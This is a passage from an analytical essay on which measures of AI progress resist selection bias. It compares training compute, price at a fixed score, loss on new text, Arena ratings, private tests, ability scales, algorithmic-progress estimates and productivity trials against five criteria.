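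A record on the index also doesn't mean that a model can do a researcher's job. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. A single round of tests can't show how fast models are improving at such work, so Epoch AI would have to give the same tasks to older or newer models to find out.

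## Which measures of AI progress resist selection?

The measures of AI progress that best resist selection either require no choice of test questions, as with the computing power used to train models, or test old and new models on the same new questions. No measure avoids every kind of selection, and some that come close reveal little about what models can do.

### Five tests for a measure

First, researchers should choose the test items before they see any results, so that nobody can pick items to suit a conclusion. Second, they should test every generation of models on the same items, because otherwise a change in the questions can look like a change in the models. Third, the units should mean something outside the test, as dollars and hours do. Fourth, failures and unsolved items should count. Fifth, companies should have little reason to train their models to score well on the measure.

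The expert surveys' task lists, for example, pass the first test but have no common unit, while METR's time horizons have a natural unit, but METR has switched to new tasks. The second and fifth tests are also hard to pass together, because the longer a set of questions stays in use, the more model generations it can compare and the more time companies have to train for it.

### Training compute

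Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers estimate it from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 among the top five language models, or about 10,000-fold in total. An operation in 2026 is the same as one in 2020, and a company wanting to inflate its figure would have to pay for the extra computing.

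The trend looks like steady exponential growth rather than acceleration, but its rate depends on which models are included. Epoch AI estimates growth of 4.4-fold a year for a wider set of AI models since 2010. Over ten years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute almost 10 million times, while 4.4-fold growth multiplies it less than 3 million times. The data include only models that Epoch AI considers notable, that their developers have announced publicly, and whose compute it can estimate. If companies disclose less about their largest models, growth will seem to slow.

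Sales of AI chips are less affected by this secrecy. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The measured growth also depends on the unit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, includes an analysis in which the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in simple operations grew 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for memory and how fast chips exchange data.

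The main weakness of compute is that it measures the resources used to build a model, not what the model can do. The chart would look the same if each fivefold increase in compute improved models less than the last.

### The price of a fixed score

We can measure AI progress by the cost of reaching a given score instead of by the best model's score. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents just under 18 months later.

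Because the questions and the score stay the same, it doesn't matter whether one point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Prices are also in dollars, a natural unit. The price decline is rapid but fairly steady, since rougher evidence suggests that the 13-fold rate goes back to November 2021.

The choice of benchmark still affects how fast prices appear to fall. They fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Rates can differ widely even between two mathematics tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024.

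How fast prices fall also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance. Right truncation can therefore mislead here too, because a score that models first reached in 2026 has been through only the fast phase. Newer scores will seem to get cheaper faster even if every score follows the same path. Researchers can avoid this by comparing scores at the same age. The GPQA example works out to about 80-fold a year, six times the average, so it isn't typical.

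Leaked questions can distort prices too, because a small, cheap model that has seen the answers can reach the target score. In a comment on the article, Nils H. Lehr pointed out that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so part of the price drop may come from subsidies rather than better technology.

Averaging over more models gives a much smaller fall in price. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. At constant capability, the price per token (a word or piece of a word) fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. For comparison, a 13-fold fall is a drop of 92%. The estimates differ mainly because Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model that could reach a score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale.

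Zhu also tracked the price of each existing product, a method that government statisticians use for software, and found a fall of only 7% a year. AI companies seldom cut a model's price by much. Instead, they release a better model at a similar price, and this method largely misses the improvement.

Zhu's index needs a capability scale with equal steps, and the results show that the choice of benchmarks can change the estimated gaps between models while barely changing their ranking. Six of the benchmarks that linked older and newer models showed signs of leaked questions. Leaving them out produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.998 with the original. But under two of the three ways of handling measurement error, it lowered the estimated yearly fall in the logarithm of the price by 0.40 to 0.51, compared with a headline estimate of 0.51. Under the third method, the change was smaller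 and could have been zero.

Buyers ultimately pay for finished work. Zhu couldn't establish that the price of a completed task, adjusted for capability, had fallen, but the data for that test covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's study.

### Prediction loss on new text

Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text, and their loss measures how badly they predict it. For a single token,

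loss = −log₂(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A language model's loss on a token is one bit if it gave the right token a probability of 1/2, and three bits if the probability was 1/8. Researchers average the loss over a long text and convert it into bits per character, because models divide text into tokens differently. Text written after a model's training ended can't have leaked into its training data, every token counts toward the average, and nobody has to write questions.

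Comparing model generations fairly is still difficult. If models from 2023 and 2026 are both tested on a news article from December 2026, the older one will do worse partly because it has never encountered the latest people and products, which makes progress look faster than it is. Testing each model on text written just after its own training would remove that disadvantage, but the models would then be tested on different texts. Some of the newer text also comes from AI, which may make it easier for models to predict.

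After a model has learned to predict text, companies also train it to give helpful answers, which can make its predictions worse. They rarely publish the probabilities it assigns to text either, so there are few comparable figures for today's leading models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed losses from earlier research papers, warns that researchers may have chosen more favourable ways of evaluating their models over time.

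Loss has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. Improvements shrink as models approach the floor, so loss could level off while models are still gaining useful abilities.

### Head-to-head ratings

Ratings based on contests between models seem to avoid saturation, since the opponents keep improving. On the Arena website, people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers to the same question. The votes produce Elo ratings like those in chess. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists March 2026 ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic's best model, 1,495 for xAI's, 1,494 for Google's and 1,481 for OpenAI's. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time.

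A small gap between two models' ratings could mean that the models are almost equally good, or that most questions are too easy to separate them. Suppose voters split evenly between a new model and an old one on 80% of questions, and always prefer the new one on the other 20%. The new model then wins 60% of the votes, which gives it a lead of 70 points. However much it improves, its lead can't grow unless people ask harder questions or notice differences they had missed.

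Human judges can also reach their limit. In a December 2026 analysis, Epoch AI reported that US adults could identify images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as AI-made about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the rate was 54%, barely better than guessing, so further improvement in the images would hardly show up in this measure.

The Arena's questions also change from month to month as its users do, and a company can raise its models' ratings by training them to write in a style voters like. Games such as chess avoid both problems because they have fixed rules and a clear winner, but a chess rating measures only skill at chess.

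### New and private tests

Keeping questions private makes it harder for companies to train on them, and writing new ones every year makes it harder still. The main problem with writing new questions is keeping the difficulty constant. Progress will look too slow if the 2027 edition of a test is harder than the 2026 edition, and too fast if it is easier.

The solution is to test some of the same models on both editions. If a model from 2025 scores 40% on the first edition and 30% on the second, the second is harder, and researchers can adjust for the difference. But this works only while old models remain available, and METR has already had to use substitutes for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

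Outsiders can't check private tests for errors in the answer key, as FutureHouse did with Humanity's Last Exam. Private tests are also often small. Near a score of 50%, a test of 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so sampling error could hide a year of real progress.

Work that someone needed done anyway is a good source of new test items, because nobody chose it to make models look good or bad. Epoch AI did this when it tested six models on tasks from its own work, though a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show how far short each model fell.

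### Scales tied to people or to the demands of a task

Another approach is to define the points on a scale before testing the models. ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a system that Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature*, rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and types of knowledge. For most fields of knowledge, level 1 corresponds to elementary school, level 3 to high school and level 5 to graduate study or beyond. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's score on an ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time on questions that demand no higher level of any other ability.

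Unlike an ECI score, a model's ADeLe score doesn't change when other models are added to the comparison. Among the 21 language models with ADeLe scores, the best scores have risen in a roughly straight line on most scales. This is only weak evidence against acceleration, because the data leave out Anthropic's Claude models and no question is rated above 5. The strongest models now score above 5 on every scale, so ADeLe is least reliable for the period when the ECI shows faster progress. ADeLe also depends on choices about which abilities to measure and where to get the questions, and the steps between its levels may not be equal.

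Human scores can make an existing index easier to interpret. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds groups of people to the statistical model behind the ECI as though they were AI models. It then gives the date when the AI trend line reaches each group's level.

| Group | Estimated capability | AI trend reaches this level |
|---|---|---|
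| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The lab got the dates by drawing a straight line through the scores of leading models. Any straight line would have spaced the dates evenly relative to the scores, so the spacing of 14 or 15 months per unit can't show whether progress was steady or sped up.

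The human levels depend on which benchmarks are included. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks because they were easy for people but hard for AI. With all 38, average people came out as more capable than experts, mainly because researchers had tested average people on common-sense questions and experts on difficult science. The lab removed the eight after seeing how they affected the scale. Most groups of people also have only two to four scores. The top-performer level is based on two, one from a medal-winning mathematician and one from the best player on a geography test.

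### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Models improve partly because companies use more compute and partly because they use it more efficiently. Researchers call the second kind of improvement algorithmic progress, and usually express it as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Nobody can observe this quantity directly.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates it with a formula of the form

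*C* = *k* × log(*F*) + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute and *b* is the quality of its algorithms. To find *k*, the researchers compared models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. They then calculated *b* for each model and followed it over time. Each year, models needed about six times less training compute to reach the same capability. Better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units of capability a year, roughly half of the total gain.

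*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how these estimates can go wrong when they compare models from different companies. Suppose one company with excellent algorithms reaches a certain loss using one trillion tokens of training data, while a competitor with weaker algorithms needs four trillion to reach the same loss that year. If a researcher assumes that the two companies' algorithms were equally good, the extra data will seem to have made no difference. The researcher will then credit better algorithms with nearly all the improvement from one year to the next, although much of it came from more data.

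The bias can also go the other way. If the companies with the best algorithms also use the most data, the method attributes gains from algorithms to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. Whitfill simulated both cases using the years and dataset sizes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The true rate of progress in the simulations was 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and the hidden quality of the algorithms was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact estimates depend on how much Whitfill assumed companies' algorithms differ in quality.

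Some evidence suggests that *Algorithmic progress in language models* overestimated the rate of algorithmic progress. In experiments that kept the algorithms fixed, doubling the data reduced the part of the loss that depends on data by about 23%, while the estimate from published models implies a reduction of less than 3%. Taken at face value, this gap means the paper overstated the rate about ninefold. Whitfill calls this only a first-pass estimate, because the experiments and the published models differ in many ways, including size.

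A bias can create apparent acceleration only if it changes over time. If companies with weaker algorithms increasingly tried to catch up by using more data, algorithmic progress would seem to speed up. The Rosetta Stone method is less exposed to this problem because *k* comes from models with the same recipe, though it still covers only models that companies chose to release.

A second difficulty is that some innovations save a larger share of compute in larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that growing compute may explain much of the measured algorithmic progress. For example, a method might halve the compute needed for a small model but cut it tenfold for a large one. As companies train larger models, the measured benefit would rise from twofold to tenfold, even with no new ideas. Progress can also look endless or absent depending on the older algorithm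 used for comparison. Experiments that vary the algorithm and the compute separately give more reliable answers, but only for the innovations and model sizes that someone can afford to test.

### Results outside tests

Randomised trials measure how using AI affects people's work. Researchers choose the outcome first and assign the AI at random, so they can't pick the users who benefited most. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with access to an AI code-suggestion tool completed 26% more tasks, with a wide 95% interval of about 6% to 46%.

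Results from separate trials are hard to combine into a trend. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which newer tools made experienced developers 19% less productive. Plotting this result after the earlier one would suggest that AI had got worse, but the developers and their work were different. To measure a change of pace, researchers would have to repeat the same trial with each generation of AI. Finding people willing to work without AI will also get harder as more people rely on it.

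Demirer and colleagues used one method to compare several generations of AI coding tools. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, they matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Adoption wasn't random, so they also applied the method to coding tools without AI, to check that it didn't find effects where there should be none.

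The effect depended heavily on the outcome measured. With all the tools together, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. The number of commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps did not. Someone could therefore make the effect look revolutionary by reporting only lines of code, or make it look absent by reporting only app usage.

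Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller effects on finished software to the steps that still need people, such as reviewing code. If writing code takes 40% of the time needed to produce a program, and AI speeds up only that part, the total time can fall by at most 40%.

| Speed of writing code | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs finished in the same time | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.67 |

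The AI doubles its speed at each of the first three steps, but the gains in finished programs get smaller. If AI became good enough to take over the reviewing too, output could jump after only a small improvement in ability. Results can therefore improve faster or slower than capability does.

Adoption affects the totals too. If a tool raises each user's output by 30%, and the share of developers using it goes from 10% to 50% to 90%, total output is 3%, then 15%, then 27% higher than without the tool. The gain grows fivefold between the first two stages, even though the tool hasn't changed. Companies also need time to reorganise their work, so a new ability may not affect output until years after it appears in tests. These measures resist benchmark selection because developers don't release apps to demonstrate AI progress, but they can't show precisely when capability changed.

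### How the measures compare

The table applies the five tests to each measure. For measures without test questions, "fixed in advance" refers to the rule for calculating the measure. "Partly" means the answer depends on how researchers carry out the measurement.

| Measure | Fixed in advance | Same items for every generation | Natural units | Failures count | Little incentive to train towards it |
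|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only announced models | Yes |
| Price of a fixed score | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly, unreached scores have no price | No |
| Loss on new text | Yes | Partly, old models lack recent knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arena ratings | No | No | Partly, chance of winning | Yes | No |
| New private tests | Yes | Partly, if old models remain available | Usually no | Yes | Partly |
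| ADeLe | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| ECI with human baselines | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Algorithmic progress | Partly | Partly | Yes | No, only released models | Yes |
| Randomised trials | Yes | No, unless repeated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software releases | Yes | No, software changes | Partly, releases differ in size | Partly | Yes |
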